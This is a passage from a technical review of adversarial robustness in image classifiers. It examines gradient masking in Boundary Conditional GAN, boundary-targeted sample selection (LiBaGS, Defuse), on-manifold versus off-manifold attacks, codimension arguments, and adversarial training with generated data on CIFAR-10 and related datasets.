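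Part of the problem may be how Sun and colleagues ran the attack. It also left the adversarially trained classifier with 34.4% accuracy and an undefended MNIST classifier with 32.6%. Perhaps the search stopped too early, or the software imposed a limit that the paper doesn't mention. On Fashion-MNIST, Boundary Conditional GAN was slightly more accurate under this attack (85.9%) than without it (85.4%). The attack used only 1,000 test images, so chance could explain the difference, but the attack clearly had almost no effect.

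Defensive distillation shows how misleading the FGSM and PGD columns can be. This older defence trains a second network on the class probabilities that a first network produces. During training, it divides the network's raw scores by a constant called the temperature, here 100. At test time it drops the division, which makes the scores far larger than usual, and the gradient vanishes, as in Croce and Hein's rescaling example. An attack can avoid this by using the raw scores instead of the probabilities, as *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) points out. In the table, distillation reaches 75.1% under PGD, almost twice as much as adversarial training, but 0% under Carlini–Wagner.

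Boundary Conditional GAN has the same flat results under FGSM and PGD. Vanishing gradients of this kind can't fully explain this, because the Carlini–Wagner attack should then have broken the defense too. Either something else hides the useful gradients, or that attack failed for an unrelated reason.

Sun and colleagues also measure the average size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's prediction. On CIFAR-10 they report 2.00 for their own defence, 1.84 for distillation and 0.41 for adversarial training with PGD. By this measure distillation is more than four times as robust as adversarial training, even though the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the distilled classifier on every image. The measure is evidently unreliable for classifiers that defeat PGD the way distillation does, so the 2.00 adds little evidence that their own defence is robust.

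None of this proves that the defence fails. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the warning signs are not a conclusive test, although its main concern is masked defences that pass. Nobody seems to have published a re-evaluation of Boundary Conditional GAN with AutoAttack or an adaptive attack, so gradient masking is an inference from the table, though a fairly strong one. I wouldn't count the 80% as evidence that boundary samples give robustness.

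Sun and colleagues could have run most of the missing checks. Athalye and colleagues had published the warning signs a year earlier, in a paper that Sun and colleagues cite when they dismiss rival defences. The longer checklist by Carlini and colleagues is dated 18 February 2019, probably too late to influence the experiments.

### Filling sparse regions near the boundary

A sample can be close to the boundary and still be useless, either because the training set already has plenty of similar examples or because the sample is unrealistic. Moturu, Goldenberg and Taati (2026), in *LiBaGS*, therefore require a useful sample to meet three conditions:

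- It lies near the decision boundary.
- Real examples are sparse around it.
- It resembles real data.

Their method doesn't generate anything itself. It takes a pool of candidates from any generator and chooses which to keep, using features from a network instead of raw pixels. For each candidate z, it computes an importance r(z) by multiplying three numbers: how close the top two class probabilities are, how uncertain the whole prediction is, and how closely the candidate resembles real data. It then tries to minimise

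J = ∫ r(z) / (n·p(z) + m·q(z)) dz.

Here n is the number of real examples and p their density, so n·p(z) is the amount of real data around z. Likewise, m·q(z) is the amount of synthetic data placed there. The formula assumes that the error in a region shrinks in proportion to the number of examples in it. The best allocation is

m·q(z) = √(r(z)/λ) − n·p(z), or zero if this is negative,

where λ is a constant that makes the total come to m.

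Suppose there are only two regions. Region A has an importance of 4 and contains 10 real examples, while region B has an importance of 1 and contains 40. We have 50 synthetic samples to place.

| Placement | Calculation | J |
|---|---|---|
| No synthetic samples | 4/10 + 1/40 | 0.425 |
| 25 in each region | 4/35 + 1/65 | 0.130 |
| All 50 in region A | 4/60 + 1/40 | 0.092 |

The rule puts all 50 samples in region A. If 1/√λ is 30, region A gets 2 × 30 − 10 = 50, and region B gets none because 30 − 40 is negative. Region B gets samples only after region A has received 70. With 100 samples to place, region A gets 90 and region B gets 10.

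LiBaGS also decides how many samples to add. Each new sample in a region lowers J by less than the one before, and the method stops when the best remaining gain falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.002, it would put 35 samples in region A and stop. Another rule discourages near-duplicates.

The formula gives a synthetic sample the same weight as a real one, which is optimistic. If each synthetic sample had only a fifth of that weight, putting all 50 in region A would lower J to 0.225 instead of 0.092. The importance score may also be least reliable where the real data are sparse, because it comes from a model trained only on those data.

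Moturu and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks. "Two moons" is a standard toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, and here the training set had a deliberate gap near the boundary. The second task was telling handwritten 3s from 8s, and the third was telling cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 with 25 real training images per class. The figures are average clean accuracies over five runs, in per cent:

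| Task | Real data only | Random candidates | Most uncertain candidates | LiBaGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 88.6 | 93.0 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 3s and 8s | 93.9 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| Cats and dogs | 80.4 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 81.6 |

Random selection gives at least about two thirds of the improvement on every task. On cats and dogs, LiBaGS beats random selection by 0.4 points, but each method's results vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Choosing the most uncertain candidates, the rule closest to Boundary Conditional GAN, does worse than random selection on both image tasks.

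The candidate pools were also unusually helpful. The two-moons pool included points made for the boundary region, and the digits pool included difficult real digits held back from training. The cats and dogs came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a vast outside collection of pictures. These experiments therefore show that filling a known gap can raise clean accuracy, at least when good candidates are available. Moturu and colleagues ran no attacks, so their experiments provide no evidence about robust accuracy.

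### Aimed samples in adversarial training

Ghosh and colleagues did run attacks, and their experiment is a much better test of aiming. They started with a million CIFAR-10-like images from a diffusion model and used adversarial training throughout. They tested whether a well-chosen fifth of those images could replace the full million.

Their best method passes each image through an ordinary classifier and takes the features from its second-to-last layer. It groups these features into clusters, then looks for images almost equally far from the two nearest cluster centres. Such an image probably lies near a boundary between classes. A simpler method picks the images on which the classifier is least confident.

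Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at a budget of about 8/255, was 49.2% with no generated images and 58.4% with all one million. A random fifth of the images gave 54.2%, the fifth with the lowest confidence gave 55.0%, and a fifth chosen by clustering gave 57.2%. Choosing by clustering therefore closed about 70% of the gap between a random fifth and the full set. It also cut training time from 57 hours to 15, because the smaller set needed fewer passes.

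Robust accuracy was highest when the extra training data mixed images near the decision boundary with others. On CIFAR-10, the best mix had 40% of the images near the boundary and 60% chosen at random from the rest. On SVHN, with a smaller share of the extra data, the best mix had 60% near the boundary. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the need for a mix to overfitting, since a classifier trained on too many boundary images adapts to them and gets too few ordinary ones.

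They also adjusted the diffusion model to generate boundary images directly. Training on 200,000 images, including the usual share of ordinary ones, then gave 57.4% robust accuracy. This saved the time needed to generate the full million, but adjusting the model for too long made its images worse and less varied, which lowered robust accuracy.

Aiming the generator at the decision boundary makes generated data more efficient, but on CIFAR-10 it didn't beat using all the generated samples. The gains also came from combining boundary samples with adversarial training, so they aren't evidence that boundary samples can replace it.

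### Finding errors in latent space

*Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) searches for actual mistakes instead of uncertain predictions. It trains a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images, encodes each image as 10 or 15 numbers, changes them slightly and decodes the result into a new picture. If the classifier's answer for the new picture differs from the original image's label, Defuse keeps the picture as a possible error. In a collection of German traffic signs, for example, it found 50 km/h signs that the classifier read as 80 km/h.

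The possible errors tend to occur close together in the space of codes, known as the latent space. Slack and colleagues grouped them into clusters and, for MNIST and SVHN, showed ten pictures from each cluster to five paid workers. If the workers' labels disagreed with the classifier on more than half of the pictures, the researchers counted the cluster as an error region and gave every picture from it the workers' most common label. They labelled the traffic signs themselves. They then retrained the classifier on the original data plus 256 new pictures from each region, and tested it on 256 others.

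| Dataset | Error regions | Accuracy in them before | Accuracy in them after | Test accuracy before | Test accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 29.1% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| SVHN | 6 | 31.2% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| Traffic signs | 8 | 27.8% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 97.7% |

Retraining on the individual errors that workers had labelled, without generating more samples from each cluster, raised accuracy in the regions to only 58.3% on MNIST and 65.4% on SVHN. This is good evidence that generated samples can correct a coverage gap once someone has found and labelled it.

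Slack and colleagues' results are much weaker evidence about gaps that nobody has found. The test pictures came from the same narrow clusters as the new training pictures, so many were probably very similar to pictures used in training. The search may also be narrow. In the published algorithm, the changes to an MNIST code come from a distribution centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Taken literally, this shifts every number in the code upwards by roughly the same amount, so the search explores only one direction from each image. Slack and colleagues didn't test whether the corrected classifiers resist small pixel changes, and they suggest that robustness to natural-looking errors behaves differently from robustness to ordinary adversarial examples.

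### Uncertain labels near the boundary

All of these methods need labels for pictures that can be hard to label. A picture on the classifier's boundary may be an obvious frog if the boundary is in the wrong place, and the correct label is then easy to assign and very useful. But if the boundary is in the right place, the picture may be halfway between two classes and have no correct label. A generator guided only by the classifier's uncertainty can't distinguish these cases.

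In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues trained GANs to produce pictures near the decision boundaries of simple two-class classifiers, such as one for 7s and 1s. They generated 15,000 pictures for each classifier and kept those with nearly undecided predictions, which removed 86% of the pictures on average. This filtering also raised the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones, by 250 points, a very large loss of realism. They note that many pictures near the boundary are noise, although a careful selection includes digits that people also find ambiguous.

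The workers in the Defuse study had similar trouble. On MNIST, 78.9% of them on average chose the most common label for a picture in the error regions, compared with 87.2% for other generated pictures. On SVHN, the figures were 66.6% and 83.2%. Five workers labeled each picture, so 66.6% means that typically only three or four agreed.

Boundary Conditional GAN labels each sample with the class requested from the generator. The GAN's second network checks that the picture shows this class, but it may share the classifier's gaps. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that wrongly labelled samples reduce clean accuracy, which fell from 90.9% to 85.4% on Fashion-MNIST. Lee and colleagues would have trained the classifier to treat similar samples as belonging to no class. This is sensible for detecting strange inputs but would be wrong for an unusual frog, which should still be classified as a frog.

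LiBaGS uses a compromise called a soft label, which divides the label between classes:

soft label = (1 − a) · requested class + a · model's prediction.

The weight a on the model's prediction is 1 on the boundary and falls towards 0 away from it. Suppose the generator was asked for a cat, the model predicts 40% cat and 60% dog, and a is 0.6. The soft label is then 64% cat and 36% dog. This avoids false certainty about an ambiguous picture. But exactly on the boundary, the label is the model's prediction, so training on it teaches the new classifier to keep the old boundary. If that boundary is in the wrong place, the soft label preserves the error that the sample was supposed to correct.

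Label errors may matter less in practice than this suggests. On SVHN, Ghosh and colleagues found almost no difference between true labels and labels guessed by a classifier, even for their selected images. However, that classifier was at least 94% accurate on ordinary SVHN images, and the selected sets included many images away from the boundary.

Human labelling avoids the circularity, and clustering keeps the work manageable. Defuse needed labels for only ten pictures per cluster. Adversarial training needs no new human labels, because each altered image keeps the label of its original. This works well when the original is clearly a frog, but if a generated picture is already halfway between a cat and a dog, even a small change might make the original label wrong.

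## Can realistic samples reach the places where attacks land?

Methods that aim a generator at the decision boundary try to keep their samples realistic, but ordinary attacks don't have to produce realistic images. An attacker can move a CIFAR-10 image in 3,072 directions, and only a few of them lead to other realistic images. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimate the dimension of the manifold of realistic images, which is the number of independent ways such an image can vary. Depending on the method, they get 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10 and 13 to 38 for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. If attacks on CIFAR-10 succeed mainly in the other 3,000 or so directions, a generator can produce any number of realistic images without placing one where the errors are.

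### How far attacks leave the manifold

Stutz and colleagues tested this on FONTS, a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. A program generates its images by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Six numbers describe the transformation, so the manifold for a given letter and typeface has six dimensions. They attacked these 28 × 28 images with a version of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. For each attacked image, they searched over values of the six numbers to find the closest image the program could have produced.

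That closest image was almost always the original. The distance to the manifold was therefore nearly the full length of the attacker's change, so the attack had left the manifold at almost a right angle. Nobody knows the true manifold for EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, so the team approximated it around each image with a flat surface through 50 neighbouring images and got the same result.

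The right angle doesn't show that leaving the manifold makes attacks easier, because a random direction in 784 dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to a six-dimensional surface. On average, less than 1% of the random direction's squared length lies along such a surface, and only 6.4% lies along a 50-dimensional one. The measurement does show that attacks don't favour directions along the manifold.

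Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect attacks to leave the manifold at a right angle. If a classifier generalises well, its loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold near a given image, so moving along the manifold barely changes the loss. The gradient then has almost no component along the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient moves almost directly away from it. This argument doesn't hold in a coverage gap, where the loss on realistic images can be high.

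Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) make a more direct comparison in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*. They trained a GAN to imitate CIFAR-10 and looked for the smallest change to a generated picture that altered a classifier's answer. They searched once among only the pictures that the GAN could produce, and once among all possible pictures. The figures below give the size of the change as a share of the original picture's norm (its straight-line distance from solid black). A quarter of the pictures needed an even smaller change.

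| Classifier | Change within the GAN's range | Any change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| Adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% |

For the ordinary network, the nearest error was about 30 times closer when the attacker could leave the GAN's range. Adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest error tenfold for this unrestricted attacker, but by only 40% for one confined to the range. The exact ratios are uncertain because the GAN is an imperfect copy of the manifold and a search may miss the smallest change, but these errors are unlikely to explain a 30-fold difference.

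### Errors on the manifold

An attacker can also stay on the manifold by changing an image's code instead of its pixels. Let z be the code of an image with label y, dec the decoder and f the classifier. The latent-space attack of Stutz and colleagues solves

max over ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y),

where ζ is the change to the code and η, here 0.3, limits its size. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each class, so that a changed 8 should remain an 8. Successful attacks removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover. They were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

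These errors behave like ordinary generalisation errors. The team trained classifiers on 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of the latent-space attack fell together, most clearly on FONTS and EMNIST. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except when the classifiers had adversarial training. For one simple type of network, ordinary attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time, whatever the test error.

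The FONTS result is evidence against premise 4, the claim that training on generated examples moves the boundary to where it should be. The FONTS program draws samples from the true manifold and always labels them correctly, so no generator could do better. With 160 times as many of these samples, ordinary training corrected many errors on the manifold but almost none beside it.

Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on latent-space attacks instead of PGD attacks. This on-manifold adversarial training greatly reduced test error on FONTS when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on EMNIST and mostly disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the decoders were less accurate. It also disappeared when a single decoder served all classes, because some changes to the latent codes then turned one character into another without changing the training label. Random changes to the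 codes didn't help. On-manifold training did not change robustness to ordinary attacks.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that the experiments in this line of work used synthetic data and small datasets. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Lin, Lau and colleagues used more varied photographs, about 77,000 from ten broad groups of ImageNet classes. They trained StyleGAN, a type of GAN, on most of them, then replaced every photograph in both the training and test sets with the closest picture the generator could produce. All the replacements lie exactly on the generator's manifold, so errors in approximating the manifold can't affect the result.

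On these pictures, on-manifold adversarial training gave almost no protection against ordinary attacks, even though its samples were chosen to be as difficult as possible for the classifier. Training with a one-step latent attack raised clean accuracy from 74.7% to 80.8%, but accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack at 4/255 rose only from 0.00% to 0.03%. With a five-step latent attack in training, clean accuracy was 78.1% and accuracy under PGD was 0.25%.

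### Covering the space around the manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) traces the difficulty to codimension, the dimension of the whole space minus the dimension of the manifold. A sheet of paper in a room has codimension 1, so a point can move off it only towards the front or the back. The CIFAR-10 manifold has codimension above 3,000.

To resist every change of length up to ε, a classifier must be right throughout the ε-tube, the set of all points within ε of the manifold. If the manifold is a sheet of paper, the tube is a slightly thicker sheet. The tube has the full dimension d of the surrounding space, even if the manifold's dimension k is much smaller.

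Consider a flat k-dimensional sheet with sides of length s, and place a ball of radius 1 around each sample. The number of balls needed to cover the sheet depends on k and s but not on d. To cover the tube of radius 1 around the sheet, the number n must satisfy

n ≥ π^(−k/2) · [Γ(d/2 + 1) / Γ((d − k)/2 + 1)] · s^k,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For a fixed k, the bound grows like (d − k)^(k/2). When k = 2, it is simply d·s²/(2π). A grid of 225 samples covers a 20 × 20 sheet in a space of any dimension, but the tube needs at least about 6,500 balls in 102 dimensions and 32,000 in 502. For a 20-dimensional sheet in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the tube needs nearly 10^20 times as many balls as the sheet.

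A tube of radius 1 and codimension 100 shows where the extra volume is. The share of the tube within a distance r of the sheet is r^100. Since 0.9^100 is about 0.00003, around 99.997% of the volume lies more than 0.9 from the sheet. A sample on the sheet has a ball of radius 1 around it, and by Pythagoras' theorem the part of the ball at height 0.9 reaches only

√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44

along the sheet. Half of the tube's volume is even further out, beyond 0.993, where the ball reaches at most 0.12. With the 225-sample grid on a two-dimensional sheet, the balls cover the whole sheet but only about 3% of the tube. At a height of exactly 1 each ball covers a single point above its sample, so no finite number of samples on the sheet can finish the job.

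The balls represent perfect adversarial training, which makes the classifier right everywhere within the budget around each training image. Ordinary training guarantees less, because it only teaches the classifier the labels of the samples themselves. The theorem proves that training guarantees nothing outside the balls, not that the classifier is wrong there. It also assumes that the balls have the same radius as the tube. At height 0.5 above the sheet, a ball of radius 1 reaches 0.87 along it, so if the classes are far enough apart, training with a budget of 1 can protect a tube of radius 0.5 with only slightly denser samples, whatever the codimension.

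Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tried adversarial training on two parallel 20 × 20 sheets, one for each class, placed 2 apart. As they raised the codimension, attacks succeeded with smaller and smaller changes. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 samples helped, particularly at low codimension, but the network was still less robust than a much simpler classifier that used only the 450.

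### How the boundary extends away from the data

The simpler classifier was nearest neighbours, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. On the two sheets, its labels were correct under every attack tested. All its training samples were on the manifold, so on-manifold samples can be enough for robustness to off-manifold attacks.

The proof needs only the distances involved. Suppose that every realistic picture is at least r away from the ideal boundary midway between the classes, which puts frogs and trucks at least 2r apart. An attacker moves a frog by ε. The altered picture is still at least 2r − ε from every truck. If every realistic frog has a training example within δ, the altered picture is at most ε + δ from a frog in the training set. The classifier is therefore right if ε + δ < 2r − ε, or

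δ < 2(r − ε).

Codimension doesn't appear in the condition. A learner that is guaranteed to be correct only inside balls of radius r needs δ ≤ r − ε, so its samples must be half as far apart. On flat sheets it needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many samples, or about 1,000 times as many for k = 20.

This changes the objection to generated data, because realistic samples can also determine the labels off the manifold if the learner extends them sensibly. Nearest neighbours extends them straight outwards from the manifold, but an ordinary neural network has no such rule.

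Haldar and colleagues explain how a network with one hidden layer can be vulnerable to attack. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs. If all the inputs lie on a flat surface through the origin, training never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to that surface. That part keeps its random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. Adding more samples on the same surface, real or generated, doesn't correct them. Melamed and colleagues found this weakness in 2023, but Haldar and colleagues object that it fades if training continues long enough, because the rest of the weights keep growing.

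The weakness persists in Haldar and colleagues' own model, where each cluster of examples has a small, fixed offset in the directions outside the manifold. The network comes to rely on these offsets, which does no harm on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can change them. Haldar and colleagues prove that the change needed to flip a label shrinks as the gap between d and k grows, and that it approaches zero under an ℓ∞ budget. More samples from the same clusters would have the same offsets, so they would not obviously help.

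Real networks do seem to apply each label to a far wider range of images than it fits. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random static, followed the gradient until the network was confident enough, and counted the directions in which the resulting images varied substantially. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the count was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For real photographs of a class, it was about 10, or about 20 by another method.

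The static varies in all 3,072 directions, so much of the 3,060 dimensions may come from the starting points. The experiment mainly shows that almost any patch of static is close to an image the network confidently classifies as a cat. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where the dimension was lower. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that robustness depends on how a network classifies unrealistic inputs. Even the most robust networks had dimensions far above those of real photographs.

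Nearest neighbours is impractical for photographs. Its guarantee requires samples close to every realistic picture, and for a 20-dimensional sheet whose sides are ten times δ, a regular grid needs about 10^27 of them. The method also relies on pixel distance, which is a poor measure of how alike two images look. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell altered MNIST images to fool an adversarially trained network, using a budget of 0.5. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, while nearest neighbours kept 78% on the same images. When they designed an attack for nearest neighbours instead, it succeeded, although some of the altered digits had begun to look like the wrong class to people as well.

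Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019), in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*, tried to give a neural network the same advantage. During training, the attack can search the example's Voronoi cell instead of a ball. The cell contains every point closer to that example than to any other. When samples are dense, these cells are long in the directions that lead away from the manifold, and together they fill the tube. In practice, they stopped the attack only when it came closer to an example from another class, and they checked only the ten nearest examples from each other class. This method doesn't require choosing a budget, because the cells are smaller where two classes are close together.

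On the two parallel sheets at codimension 500, accuracy averaged over a range of budgets rose from 87% to 92%. On MNIST at a budget of 0.4, the Voronoi method kept 76.3% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had been trained for a budget of only 0.3. Retraining that network for 0.4 raised its average accuracy across budgets from 67% to 76%, still below the Voronoi method's 81%. On CIFAR-10 both methods averaged 29%. The Voronoi method was generally more accurate there under larger changes but less accurate on clean images. These tests used only FGSM and a close relative of PGD, so worst-case accuracy may be lower.

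### A limit that applies to every classifier

Even a classifier that extends its labels perfectly would have some on-manifold vulnerability. Fawzi and colleagues prove a limit that holds for any classifier, however much data it trains on. They assume that a generator produces the data from codes of d independent random numbers, each with a standard normal distribution. They also assume that the generator is smooth: in the simplest case, moving a code by a distance t changes the picture by at most L·t. If no class contains more than half of the pictures, the share whose label can be flipped by a change of size η or less is at least

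1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L this is 83%.

This is because most codes in a high-dimensional normal distribution are close to any boundary that divides them evenly. A flat boundary has the fewest codes nearby, and even then 95% of them lie within a distance of 2. A typical code in d dimensions has a length of about √d, or 10 for d = 100, so a distance of 2 is a fairly small change, and it gets smaller relative to the code's length as d grows.

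For CIFAR-10, with a GAN that uses 100-number codes, the theorem implies that a change of at most 10% of the picture's norm can flip the label of at least a quarter of the pictures. A solid mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture has a norm of 27.7, so 10% is about 2.8, more than five times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out very high robust accuracy at the budgets researchers use. The adversarially trained network in the experiment by Fawzi and colleagues failed at 0.2% of the norm, one-fiftieth of the theorem's limit, so something other than that limit made it fragile.

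The assumptions may also not hold for real photographs. If the generator only approximates the distribution of real photographs, the limit on the average smallest change gets looser by the distance between the two distributions. A generator that uses a separate function for each class isn't smooth in the required sense. The theorem also counts every change of label, including those where the image really has changed from a frog to a truck. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if small changes can't fool people, then a smooth generator with very long codes can't accurately describe natural images.

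They also prove a more encouraging result for a classifier that first replaces each input with the closest picture the generator can produce, then labels that picture. The smallest unrestricted change that flips its answer is at least half as large as the smallest one within the generator's range. In principle, this almost removes the classifier's extra weakness to changes outside that range. Purification is based on this idea, which depends on reliably finding the closest picture while under attack.

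### Training against both kinds of error

Since attacks in pixel space and attacks in latent space find different errors, Lin and colleagues trained against both. Their method, Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT), minimises the sum

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(g(w) + δ), y) + max over ‖λ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(g(w + λ)), y),

where g is the StyleGAN generator and w is the picture's code. The first term changes the pixels of the generated picture by up to 4/255, and the second changes its code by up to 0.02. Accuracy on the generated test pictures, in per cent, was:

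| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Latent-space attack, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, pixels only | 73.3 | 38.9 | 7.2 |
| Adversarial, codes only | 78.1 | 0.3 | 27.5 |
| DMAT | 78.0 | 37.9 | 20.5 |

Training on one kind of attack gave little protection against the other. DMAT kept most of both benefits, but it did not beat the specialised method on either attack. Compared with pixel-only training, it improved clean accuracy and on-manifold robustness but lost one point under PGD. When Lin and colleagues added the latent term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that also learns from unaltered images, accuracy under PGD fell more, from 46.1% to 42.6%, while clean accuracy rose from 69.9% to 73.2%.

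DMAT also did better than pixel-only training against attacks that neither term included. Its accuracy was 31.8% compared with 19.8% under an attack that adds artificial fog, and 51.4% compared with 42.0% under an ℓ2 attack. Lin and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, so all these accuracies could be too high. DMAT computes two attacks for every picture, so part of its advantage could come from the extra training examples.

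The team then tested the same classifiers on the original photographs, which the generator can't reproduce exactly. DMAT was 74.7% accurate on clean photographs and 34.6% under PGD, compared with 71.1% and 37.3% for pixel-only training. The pixel-only classifier had trained entirely on attacked StyleGAN pictures, yet it was almost as robust on real photographs as on generated ones. But those training pictures were close copies of real photographs, so the result doesn't show what attacking newly invented pictures would add.

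## Do generated samples help more when each one is attacked during training?

A generator can produce millions of new training images for a classifier. How much they help depends heavily on whether each image is attacked during training or used unchanged.

### Generated images without attacks

Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024), in *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, tested existing classifiers that had learned only from Stable Diffusion's images, and compared them with similar classifiers trained on real photographs. None had adversarial training. The attack was 20-step PGD on ImageNet with a budget of only 1/255, a quarter of the usual one. CLIP, in the last two rows, learns by matching images to captions. Accuracies are in per cent:

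| Network | Training images | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.1 | 16.7 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1.2 million generated | 42.9 | 1.3 |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.8 | 20.5 |
| ViT-B | 16 million generated | 51.0 | 5.1 |
| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.3 | 6.3 |
| CLIP | 371 million generated | 55.1 | 2.0 |

Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the gap. Under attack, the ResNet-50 trained on photographs kept 21% of its clean accuracy, while the one trained on generated images kept 3%. Increasing the ViT-B's training set from 1 million to 16 million generated images raised the share it kept under FGSM only from 14% to 17%. These figures may be too high, because single-step FGSM did more damage than 20-step PGD to one network in the comparison, which suggests that the PGD attack was poorly tuned.

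Stable Diffusion's pictures differ noticeably from ImageNet photographs, so this is a harsh test. Diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 imitate their data much better. Sehwag and colleagues gave a ResNet-18, a small network with 11 million parameters, ordinary training on a million such samples, and it labelled 94.8% of the real test images correctly. They didn't attack this classifier, but Carmon and colleagues got zero robust accuracy from ordinary training with 500,000 extra real photographs, and there is little reason to expect generated images to do better. With adversarial training on the same million samples, the ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.7% from adversarial training on the 50,000 real images.

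### Attacking every sample

Gowal and colleagues use generated data in three steps:

1. Train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.
2. Generate a large set of samples and label each one with the ordinary classifier.
3. Train a new classifier adversarially on a mixture of real and generated images.

The new classifier's weights θ minimise

α · average over real (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
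+ (1 − α) · average over generated x of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, f₀(x)) ],

where f₀ is the ordinary classifier and α is the mixing weight. At α = 1 this is adversarial training on real images alone, and at α = 0 the new classifier never sees a real image. In practice α is the share of real images in each batch. At α = 0.3, a batch of 1,024 has about 307 real images and 717 generated ones.

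The ordinary classifier labels only the unaltered sample x, and the attacked version x + δ keeps that label. The classifier can therefore label well even though it has almost no robustness. It was right on 95.68% of clean test images.

Most of the experiments used WRN-28-10, a network with 36 million parameters. Ten training runs on real images alone gave an average robust accuracy of 54.44% at 8/255, with a spread of about 0.4 points. Adding a million samples from DDPM, an early diffusion model, raised this to 60.73%. Robust accuracies for three sizes of network, in per cent, were:

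| Network | Parameters | Real images only | With 1 million samples | With 100 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 50.64 | not reported | 58.50 |
| WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 54.44 | 60.73 | 63.38 |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 57.14 | 63.58 | 66.10 |

With 100 million generated samples, the smallest network was more robust than the largest network trained without them. The 66.10% slightly exceeds the 65.87% that the best earlier classifier reached with 500,000 extra real photographs, but it took 200 times as many generated images.

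These gains don't look like gradient masking. For the best classifier, AutoAttack's two gradient-based stages reduced accuracy to 66.13%, the search for the smallest change that causes an error lowered it to 66.11%, and the black-box Square Attack caused no further errors. Sehwag and colleagues independently got a similar improvement, from 53.1% to 60.6%, by training a 46-million-parameter network with 10 million added diffusion samples.

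Gowal and colleagues found smaller gains on other datasets. A million diffusion samples raised robust accuracy from 30.0% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and from 56.8% to 60.9% on SVHN. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, robust accuracy rose from 21.6% to 26.7%, but the generator had been trained on all of ImageNet, so some of the gain may come from outside data. On ImageNet itself, 5 million samples raised robust accuracy at 4/255 by only 0.86 points, from 44.44% to 45.30%. Sehwag and colleagues gained 0.3 points on a small-image version of ImageNet.

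### Random samples miss the errors

Gowal and colleagues give two propositions about when generated data can replace real data, and both assume accurate labels. The first also assumes that the generator matches the true distribution. Training on generated data is then mathematically the same problem as training on real data, so it has the same solution for a classifier of any size.

The second proposition assumes a classifier of unlimited capacity and replaces the matching distribution with two other conditions. The generator must give every region of realistic inputs a probability above zero, which is called coverage. It must also never produce an adversarial sample, meaning an input that lies within the budget of a realistic one but that the ordinary classifier labels differently. Without adversarial samples, no two training examples conflict, so the new classifier can reduce its training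 loss to zero. Coverage extends that zero loss to the surroundings of every realistic input, and accurate labels make the classifier's answers there correct.

The ban on adversarial samples is the most revealing of these conditions, because a generated sample that landed on an off-manifold error would teach that error to the new classifier. For example, the ordinary classifier isn't robust, so it almost certainly mislabels some picture within 8/255 of a realistic frog as a truck. If the generator produced that picture, the ordinary classifier would label it "truck". Training would then push the new classifier toward "truck" at a point where adversarial training on the original frog pushes it toward "frog".

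Gowal and colleagues argue in a footnote that random sampling is unlikely to hit an adversarial example unless the generator has been trained to produce them, since even strong black-box attacks need thousands of queries to find one. The method thus relies on generated samples missing the off-manifold errors. PGD finds those errors by searching around each sample, and the generator only supplies more starting points. This also explains why the same samples do so little in ordinary training, where no attack searches around them.

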